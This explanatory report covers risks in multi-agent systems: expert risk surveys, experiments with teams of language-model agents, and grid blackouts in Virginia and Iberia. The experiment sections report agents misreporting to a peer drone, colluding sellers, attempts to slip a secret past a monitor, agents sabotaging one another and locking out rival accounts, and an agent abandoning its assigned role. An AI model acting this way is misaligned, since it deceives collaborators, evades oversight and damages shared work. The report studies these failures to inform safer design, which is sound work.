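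They regard a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and others, for the Cooperative AI Foundation, as the work closest to their own. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) summarises the report's three kinds of failure as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories are useful for agents that deal with one another, but they fit the thermostats awkwardly, because the thermostats do not compete or cooperate and fail because they all obey the same command.

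Bisconti and colleagues propose a "systemic risk horizon", a boundary beyond which a group of language models becomes unstable even if every model behaves well. They suggest its position depends on how the models are connected, how hard their reasoning is to interpret, and how far their goals have drifted apart. They also suggest measuring quantities such as how long an error takes to reach half the models.

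The proposal is presented as conceptual, and its experiments are still to come, so nobody yet knows where the horizon lies for a real system or whether there is a sharp boundary. Its most practical point is that adding more supervisors of the same kind gives little extra protection, because an AI model that closely resembles the models it checks may share their mistakes.

Reid and colleagues instead ask who could fix a failure, and divide deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on open public infrastructure that no one governs. At each higher tier, the organisation that deployed the agents controls fewer of the possible remedies.

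The framework is for language-model agents, but it also fits simpler ones. A utility that controls all its customers' thermostats can stagger its commands immediately. Competing electricity retailers whose customers' cars overload the same transformer would need a common rule, because a retailer that asked its customers to avoid the cheapest hour would lose customers to the others. The tiers therefore help in deciding who should act, but not in estimating how likely a failure is.

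### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts gave detailed ratings only for those they said they knew about. 109 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, which were defined to include conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust.

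Experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. Even if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the dangers, the average estimate was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate was roughly 5% to 10%. They were also not among the five risks that experts rated most severe without new safeguards.

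A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on a similar scale. A long blackout across several large economies might meet the financial threshold while killing far fewer than a million people. The estimate covers all these harms in every sector, not just mass deaths or infrastructure failures.

The figure may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and experts rated the subjects they specialise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

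The experts understood the risk differently, as their written comments show. One saw interactions between agents mainly as a catalyst for other dangers, which better transparency and controls could reduce. Another expected society to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen, and doubted that anyone could switch them off to find the fault. The experts also disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent failures. Saeri and colleagues point out that more data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how far back along a chain of causes people think responsibility should reach.

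## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

The simulated investors and thermostats follow fixed rules, so a modeller knows in advance how each one will react. Agents built on language models respond to whatever text they receive, including text from other agents, so researchers have to run the models to find out what a team does. The most useful experiments on masking measure both the single agent and the team, because otherwise a team's failure might only mean that the model was weak.

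### Five steps at 90%

Suppose five agents work in sequence, each does its own step correctly 90% of the time, and the result is right only if every step is. If their errors are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Checking each agent separately would show a 90% success rate and hide the system's 41% failure rate.

Multiplying the agents' success rates gives a fair warning, but it assumes that the agents fail independently. On that assumption, a chain of five agents that each succeed on 90% of jobs succeeds 59% of the time. If the same 10% of jobs defeat all five, perhaps because they run on the same model, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. Correlated errors make voting less reliable, however. A majority of five independent agents is right 99.1% of the time, but if all five fail on the same jobs, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single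 agent.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects an earlier mistake. If a checker repairs half of all errors after each step, the chain's success rate rises to 77%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested such checks by inserting mistakes into agents' responses. Letting agents challenge one another's work and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. At that best-case rate, the five-step chain would succeed 98% of the time. Faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that worked together, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other team structures.

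Finally, the sum assumes that an agent that scores 90% alone will also score 90% in the chain. Several experiments contradict this.

### Records of failed runs

Most research on failing agent teams starts from a classification called MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* To explain why teams often did little better than a single agent, they closely read 150 run records and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version with about 200 records, the three groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures.

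Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Their records make this plausible but can't prove it, since a pattern in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found one of its failure modes, repeating a step, in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so its newer classification can't be checked against successful runs. To establish causes, researchers have to change one feature of a team and keep the rest the same.

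### Agents that do well alone

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with teams of language-model agents in 15 scenarios. It sorts most of the risks into three categories. In the first, agents pursue their own rewards at the group's expense, for example by keeping prices high. In the second, the group reaches a wrong conclusion because its members defer to a majority or an authority. In the third, the team has no way to pause, ask for clarification or settle a dispute. Three further risks, including overuse of a shared resource, fit none of these categories.

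The clearest gap between agent and team appeared in a test of ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several cities share. When GPT-4o received such a request directly, it always asked what the user meant. The researchers then put the same model into small pipelines, where one agent planned a trip or interpreted a trading order and others carried it out. They ran four scenarios three times each, and the first agent never asked for clarification. In one run, it chose a Springfield itself. An engineer who tested the model alone would have seen it ask for clarification every time and approved it.

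In another experiment, five agents took turns on a medical case. The second recommended the correct treatment under current guidelines, and the third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, but also that authorities can be wrong, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs. Ten runs of one case can't establish a precise rate, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

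Majorities had a similar but weaker effect. When seven agents relied on popular sources and three on careful verification, the team accepted a false news story in six of ten runs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team that lost a correct minority view when its members criticised one another's answers.

#### A false report that costs the team nothing

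In a third experiment, one agent flew a simulated drone and had a complete map of the search area. A second drone relied on the first to learn which cells were valuable and which were hazardous. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight trials, 72 of the first agent's 128 reports (56%) were false. Most of the false reports swapped values of 1 and 2, so the second drone chose the poorer cell and left the better one to the first.

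In the one trial that Huang and colleagues print in detail, the drones still collected the highest available team score in at least three of the four rounds, because they took the two best cells despite the misreporting. The misreporting therefore would not have appeared in the team's score. In the last round, the first drone described a hazardous cell as valuable, which put the second drone at risk, although it happened to go elsewhere.

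#### Warnings and rules

The study's most practical finding is that warnings in the instructions were often insufficient. In one experiment, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server scaled every request down by the factor

(20 ÷ total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 and the rest still ask for 4, it gets 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, and half of the server's power goes to waste. Whatever the others do, an agent gets more by asking for 8 than by asking for 4.

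Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The first put the agent's own task first, the second put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents also received a report on the server's losses after every round. The second and third sets reduced the overload but did not eliminate it. Telling agents to avoid overload and showing them the server's losses was therefore not enough to prevent it, at least under a rule that rewarded the opposite behavior.

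Changing the rules seems to work better. In a related experiment, three agents competed for a graphics processor with too few cheap hours for all of them. After finishing a stage of its work, an agent could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to promote each other, and the third could not finish its job. An $80 fee shortened these alliances and reduced how often an agent failed to finish, though the researchers ran only six trials in total.

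The feared behaviours did not always appear. Simulated sellers showed signs of collusion in only 4 of 15 runs, and two agents that tried to pass a secret number past a monitor failed in all ten attempts. The models Huang and colleagues name, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already old when the study appeared in March 2026. Because there were so few runs, the study is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they happen.

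### Runaway popularity

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, with 168,480 agents and 13 models. The study adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

The new version used 48 computer-generated songs. Each agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents decided independently. In eight others, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In the last eight, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

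Without the counts, each model's judgements were very stable. When the researchers randomly split the independent agents into two groups of 720, both groups gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. Testing the agents one at a time would have found little wrong. With the counts, parallel worlds that began identically ended up with different hits. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when the order was random and for all 13 when popular songs came first.

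To measure how far the counts distorted choices, Hashemi and colleagues calculated

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts and q its share in the independent world. The result is zero if the shares are identical. Averaged over the models, it was about nine times as high as among the people in Music Lab when the order was random, and about four times as high when popular songs came first.

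People also recovered better than the language-model agents. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than early ones. Among the agents, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero when popular songs came first. The agents might have recovered in a longer experiment.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. Ruling out these differences as the cause would require running the new experiment with people. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much stronger, because the songs, models and personas were the same. However, each population used a single model, and the agents had no incentive to be accurate and could not discuss their choices.

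### Sharing information without combining it

Agents that communicate freely may still fail to use what they learn. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, which could send messages to one another or use shared files. Simple tasks included finding the largest number in the whole set, and the hardest included sorting the set. Across 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

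The researchers also gave a single agent all the data. The amount of data grew with the size of the team, so the single agent's job became harder too. These are the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Team size | Simple tasks, one agent | Simple tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
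| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The agents' behaviour often looked competent. Without instructions, they found suitable ways to communicate, such as sending everything to one agent when the task was to find a maximum. They also checked their work in more than 95% of both successful and failed runs, so visible checking did not indicate whether a run had succeeded. The most common failure was answering too early. In one team of 100, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others.

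Liu and colleagues argue that the agents usually had the information but failed to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness on simple tasks but only 62% for full success. The partial score on those tasks counts agents whose answers were close to the right one, so near misses could explain some of the gap. The logs provide more direct evidence, since in 29% of the classified runs, agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer.

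Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar gap in decisions such as hiring and investment. Groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. With most of the company's models, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 trials, which is worse than chance. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model in this test, chose correctly about 85% of the time.

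### An instruction to trust a bad peer

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a live system. Researchers therefore deliberately break or delay parts of a system to see how the whole responds, a method called *fault injection*. In *MAS-FIRE* (2026), Jia, Deng and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three agent systems, running each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3.

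Jia and colleagues got their most surprising result from a system that answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer, a second judges it, and a third corrects it if the judge finds a mistake. Without faults, GPT-5 answered 87% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 78%. The researchers then told the judge to trust the first agent unconditionally and inserted errors into the first agent's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 still solved 71% of the questions it had solved before, but GPT-5 solved only 6%. GPT-5 followed the bad instruction and let the errors through, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway.

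Weaker models don't necessarily make safer teams. When Jia and colleagues inserted false statements into a system that writes software, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 only 23%. Following the instruction hurt GPT-5 only because the instruction was wrong, and an operator can hardly rely on a model to ignore instructions. It would be better to protect the instructions from corruption or add a check that doesn't depend on them.

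The structure of the system mattered at least as much as the model. When the fault was an unworkable plan, the software-writing system, which passes work in one direction, kept as few as 44% of its successes. The table system, which sends bad answers back for correction, kept more than 89%.

The rate of local repair also overstated how often whole tasks recovered. When Jia and colleagues corrupted the commands that agents send to tools, the agents fixed every error they responded to, but sometimes completed little more than 61% of those tasks. Some of this gap may be ordinary variation, because the researchers ran each task only once and an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of the gap this variation explains.

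Language-model agents may tolerate faulty peers better than older kinds of software agent do. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared the two in networks with some unreliable members and found that language-model agents were more reliable across several layouts.

### Where coordination helped

Anthropic's most successful team of agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Its 45 agents ran on Mythos Preview, each with its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Roughly half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens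 per flaw.

Coordination was still useful. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and team members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The task also suited a team, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

Building a computer game was harder, because the agents had to fit their code together. As Anthropic increased its teams from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell, most steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding files that other agents were working on. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with much shared work. All the games were bad, and none ran at a playable speed. A manager who tracked only accepted changes would have seen great progress between model generations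 and missed these failures.

Similar agents also got in one another's way. In one game-building team, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each program was a reasonable way for an agent to get its own jobs through, but together the programs caused something like the retry storms in cloud services.

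Conflicting instructions caused more deliberate damage. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged one another's work, locked out rival accounts and disguised their own programs. Each was pursuing its assigned goal, but together they damaged the shared program.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

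The evidence on several of these failures is encouraging. Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that those with higher scores on a general intelligence index herded less. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was the best at combining scattered facts and still performed well when one of its sources lied. It also ended 98% of its 120 conflicts over the shared program in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

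More capable models aren't better at every part of teamwork. Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence. In Huang and colleagues' simulated warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs to avoid a penalty for idleness, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini never did. Leaving the role kept the agent busy, but it would be dangerous if another agent relied on that role being filled.

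Only Anthropic's experiments include models from the second half of 2026, and the company was testing its own products. The other experiments used older models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. For example, the 100% rate of failing to ask for clarification was measured on GPT-4o, and anyone could repeat the test on a newer model in an afternoon.

### From text to physical infrastructure

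None of these experiments connected agents to a grid or a road, or to a detailed simulation of one. The agents mostly took turns, and the problem did not change while they talked. A voltage dip ends before a language model finishes a sentence, so the findings apply mainly to slower work such as planning outages, scheduling repairs and advising operators.

Physical systems also have safeguards that many of the experiments left out. The second drone had no way to check the first one's reports, but a grid operator can compare an agent's report with a meter, and a relay will disconnect an overloaded line regardless of what an agent has concluded. But several physical controllers may act on a wrong plan before anyone notices, and operators can't start over with a better prompt as experimenters can.

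The results about how teams pass on work are the most likely to carry over to infrastructure, because they depend on the flow of text. Testers of California's outage-review system examined each agent individually. Given an ambiguous outage request, one agent alone might ask a question, while the complete system might produce a confident analysis. Based on the experiments, testers could give the same request to both, then repeat the test with a false statement from one agent and a note that calls that agent an expert.

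## Investigations of power grid disturbances

Unlike the experiments, investigations of grid disturbances cover real relays, generators and customers. The agents in these cases are almost all fixed-rule controllers. In northern Virginia, data centres have disconnected from the grid together at least three times since July 2024, although nearly every device worked as designed. In Spain and Portugal, power plants disconnected one after another in April 2025 until both countries lost power, and investigators found that some of those plants had not met their requirements.

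### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so the controls at each end disconnect the line and then try to switch it back on. Engineers call this automatic reclosing. On this line, the controls made three attempts at each end. Both ends made their first attempt together and the later ones separately, so the voltage dipped six times, including the dip from the initial short circuit.

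The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the timing of each voltage dip.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Device fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
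| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end recloses |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end recloses |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The line's protection worked correctly every time and cleared each fault in less than 0.07 seconds. Yet about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, and no utility equipment had disconnected them.

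Servers are sensitive to even a short dip in voltage, so a data centre has an uninterruptible power supply that takes over instantly. One kind uses batteries, either in units of 2 to 5 MW or in units of 3 to 4 kW in each rack of servers. It returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid operator sees demand drop and quickly return. Another kind uses a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and someone usually has to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

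Some data centres also count voltage dips. Typically, if there are three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. The rule is sensible for a single site because repeated dips are a sign that worse may follow. On 10 July, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reclosing sequence interacted with the counting rule.

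The event resembles the earlier example of a hundred sites with a shared trigger, but this trigger was harder to find. A site with the counting rule could ride through thousands of isolated dips, and a test with one or two dips would not reveal the rule. To foresee the loss, someone would have needed both the data centres' settings and the line's reclosing schedule, which belonged to different companies.

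A small change to either the line's reclosing settings or the data centres' dip-counting settings would have prevented most of the loss. With another 45 seconds' delay before the line's second round of reclosing attempts, there would have been at most two voltage dips in any one minute. NERC advises grid operators to take voltage-sensitive customers into account when they set up reclosing. Data centres that count dips over a longer period would need a longer delay.

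The grid coped with the sudden loss of demand. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, devices that raise voltage. NERC was more concerned about the future, because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of so much demand.

### The loss grows to 3,800 megawatts

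On 17 February 2025, about 1,500 MW again left the service area of the utility Dominion Energy, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM and Dominion's preliminary findings.

At 07:56, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. This was an ordinary component failure, and the protection system worked properly, clearing every fault within two to three cycles (at most 0.05 seconds). Dominion's timeline implies six voltage dips in about 81 seconds, nearly the same pattern as in 2024. Dominion also reports, without explaining why, that one data centre fed power back into the fault.

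Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of demand at 07:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. According to PJM, the first loss raised the voltage, which then caused more data centres to disconnect. If so, a common response turned into a cascade, because the sites that disconnected first to protect their equipment created the disturbance that caused the others to disconnect.

High voltage is a plausible cause of the second wave, but the published records leave some doubt. PJM's chart shows that total demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. The line's last two reclosing attempts also came 10 to 15 seconds before that wave, so the extra voltage dips they caused may have contributed. Confirming the cause would require synchronised records from the sites.

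The totals also differ. Dominion's two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but demand in its area fell by only 3,869 MW between 07:56 and 07:57. Some sites may have returned before others left, and ordinary demand was also changing. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first wave alone. PJM's rounded figure of 3,800 MW fits both its own measurements and Dominion's total for the area.

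More than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area disconnected from the grid within about a minute and a half. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, roughly twice the rise of 2024. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 the standard allows, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. An auditor who checked only compliance with that standard would have found good performance, even though the largest loss of demand from a single fault had grown two and a half times in two years.

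It could grow further even if nobody builds another data centre. Dominion puts the maximum demand of its two main data-centre clusters at about 4,250 MW in Loudoun County and about 2,190 MW in Prince William County. These peaks total more than 6,400 MW, though they may not coincide.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the data centres are too sensitive and "are disconnecting too early". He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics were once set to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

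### Rules for staying connected

When the data centres disconnected from the grid in 2024, NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to them, and NERC's review left open whether they should. NERC later sent the industry two alerts about large loads. Responses to one were due in January 2026, according to PJM (2025). Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* describes the other, a higher-level alert with a deadline in August 2026. It also describes voluntary guidelines and a proposal to require large data centres to register with NERC.

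On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced NERC's voluntary timetable with deadlines. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) orders NERC to file its first standards for data centres by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The 1 March date comes from the order; Henry gives 31 March.

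The first standards cover connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. They do not set a ride-through minimum, which NERC expects to add in 2027. They passed their final ballot in October, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026), and apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

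The threshold is a weakness because the hundred sites in the earlier example would all fall below it, even though they could all disconnect at the same moment.

PJM has moved faster than NERC on ride-through. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, sets these minimum times for a site to stay connected:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
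|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

After the voltage recovers, the site must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds. The draft also forbids sites from disconnecting merely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If a site's equipment makes counting unavoidable, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. New sites would have to comply from November 2026, and most existing ones a year later.

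These rules would have covered the July 2024 event, since the longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds and all six came within 82 seconds. But the exception for counting dips fits the known events so closely that one more dip, perhaps from a second damaged line in the same storm, could send every such site to backup power. Carlson and Doyle's forest had the same weakness because its planner had tuned it to the expected sparks.

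The minimum times could also create a new way for sites to disconnect together. If every owner sets equipment to disconnect as soon as the rule allows, and a deep voltage dip lasts 0.3 seconds, perhaps because a circuit breaker sticks, all the sites would go offline at once. A grid operator would need to know how much longer than the minimum each site can stay connected. Texas has adopted a ride-through rule, and Henry reports that a NERC working group recommends it as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

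### How Spain and Portugal lost power

The disturbances in Virginia ended within minutes, but on 28 April 2025 a rise in voltage cut off power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page final report of March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents its main findings.

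Grid voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields but delivers no energy on average. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

That morning, solar and wind output was normal for spring, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Power, voltage and frequency then began to swing. From 12:03 to 12:08, a swing at 0.63 cycles per second mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to power converters in one part of southern Spain, the electronics that connect plants such as solar farms to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22, a slower swing at about 0.2 cycles per second involved the whole continental grid.

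Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dropped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

The grid still looked healthy. The swings had died down, and the voltage on the main 400 kV network was below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe.

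From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Their controls kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so they also absorbed less of it and the voltage rose. Over the next 84 seconds, this is what followed:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | 317 MW |
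| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect | |
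| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

The losses before 12:33:19 add up to about 2,500 MW, although part of the 317 MW included in that total may have been a real increase in demand. Each plant that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage also stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage for the remaining plants and brought them closer to disconnecting too. Parts of the cascade took less than a second, too fast for anyone to switch on a reactor by hand.

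Automatic emergency schemes in both countries then disconnected customers because the frequency was falling. The schemes worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a power shortage, not high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Higher inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

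### High local voltage under a normal transmission voltage

The transformer near Granada linked several wind and solar plants on a 220 kV network to the 400 kV grid. Its protection responded to the voltage on the 220 kV side. At that moment the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems, so the transmission grid was still within its normal range when the first large group of plants disconnected.

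Small solar inverters, which connect rooftop panels to the grid, behaved similarly. Enlit reports that the panel found them sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage was within acceptable limits. Voltage can differ between a house and the transmission grid because transformers and local lines lie between them. Neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies could see or control most of these inverters.

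In this part of the blackout, voltages were already too high at some plants and houses while the transmission voltage looked normal. This reversed the usual pattern, in which local success hides a system-wide weakness. An average or a main-grid reading can therefore also hide a problem if it leaves out the places where agents make their decisions.

### Which units followed the rules

The panel found both equipment that obeyed unsuitable rules and equipment that did not meet its requirements.

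| Equipment or practice | What happened | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large renewable plants | Kept reactive power in fixed proportion to output | Followed Spanish rules |
| Shunt reactors | Needed staff to switch them by hand | Followed normal Spanish practice |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Acted on falling frequency but could not stop the voltage rise | Met its requirements |
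| Several large conventional generators | Supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time | Fell short, unless they had exemptions |
| Protection at many plants | Disconnected at too low a voltage or without a delay | Broke requirements in some cases and did not suit the grid's needs in others |

Spain's renewable plants could have done more to control voltage. EPRI (2025) notes that the rules had long required them to have this ability, but the grid operator did not plan to use it until the last quarter of 2025. Conventional generators had little incentive to improve because the rules set no standard for response speed and no financial penalty for missing the target.

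The rules also left almost no safety margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The gap was 5 kV at best, or about 1%. At 435 kV, an older plant could disconnect even if both it and the grid operator were following the rules.

The blackout is only partly a case of masking, because some of the disconnections would not have happened if every unit had been compliant. But the renewable plants would still have absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell, and the margin would have been just as narrow. The events in Virginia are a purer case, because replacing every relay and backup supply with one that worked perfectly would have changed nothing.

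### The dispute over responsibility

The panel left the question of blame to national authorities. Spain's large utilities and its grid operator, Red Eléctrica, have each had reason to emphasise the other's failures.

In June 2026, Marina Serrano, president of the utilities' association Aelec, blamed Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Serrano said it had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional generators that spin in step with the grid. Serrano also accused it of failing to correct a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

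EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) supports parts of this criticism. It found that the number of scheduled generators able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody replaced one that became unavailable the night before the incident. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which may have made it harder for them to track the grid's condition. The review also describes frequent earlier disconnections due to high voltage as symptoms of a systemic problem.

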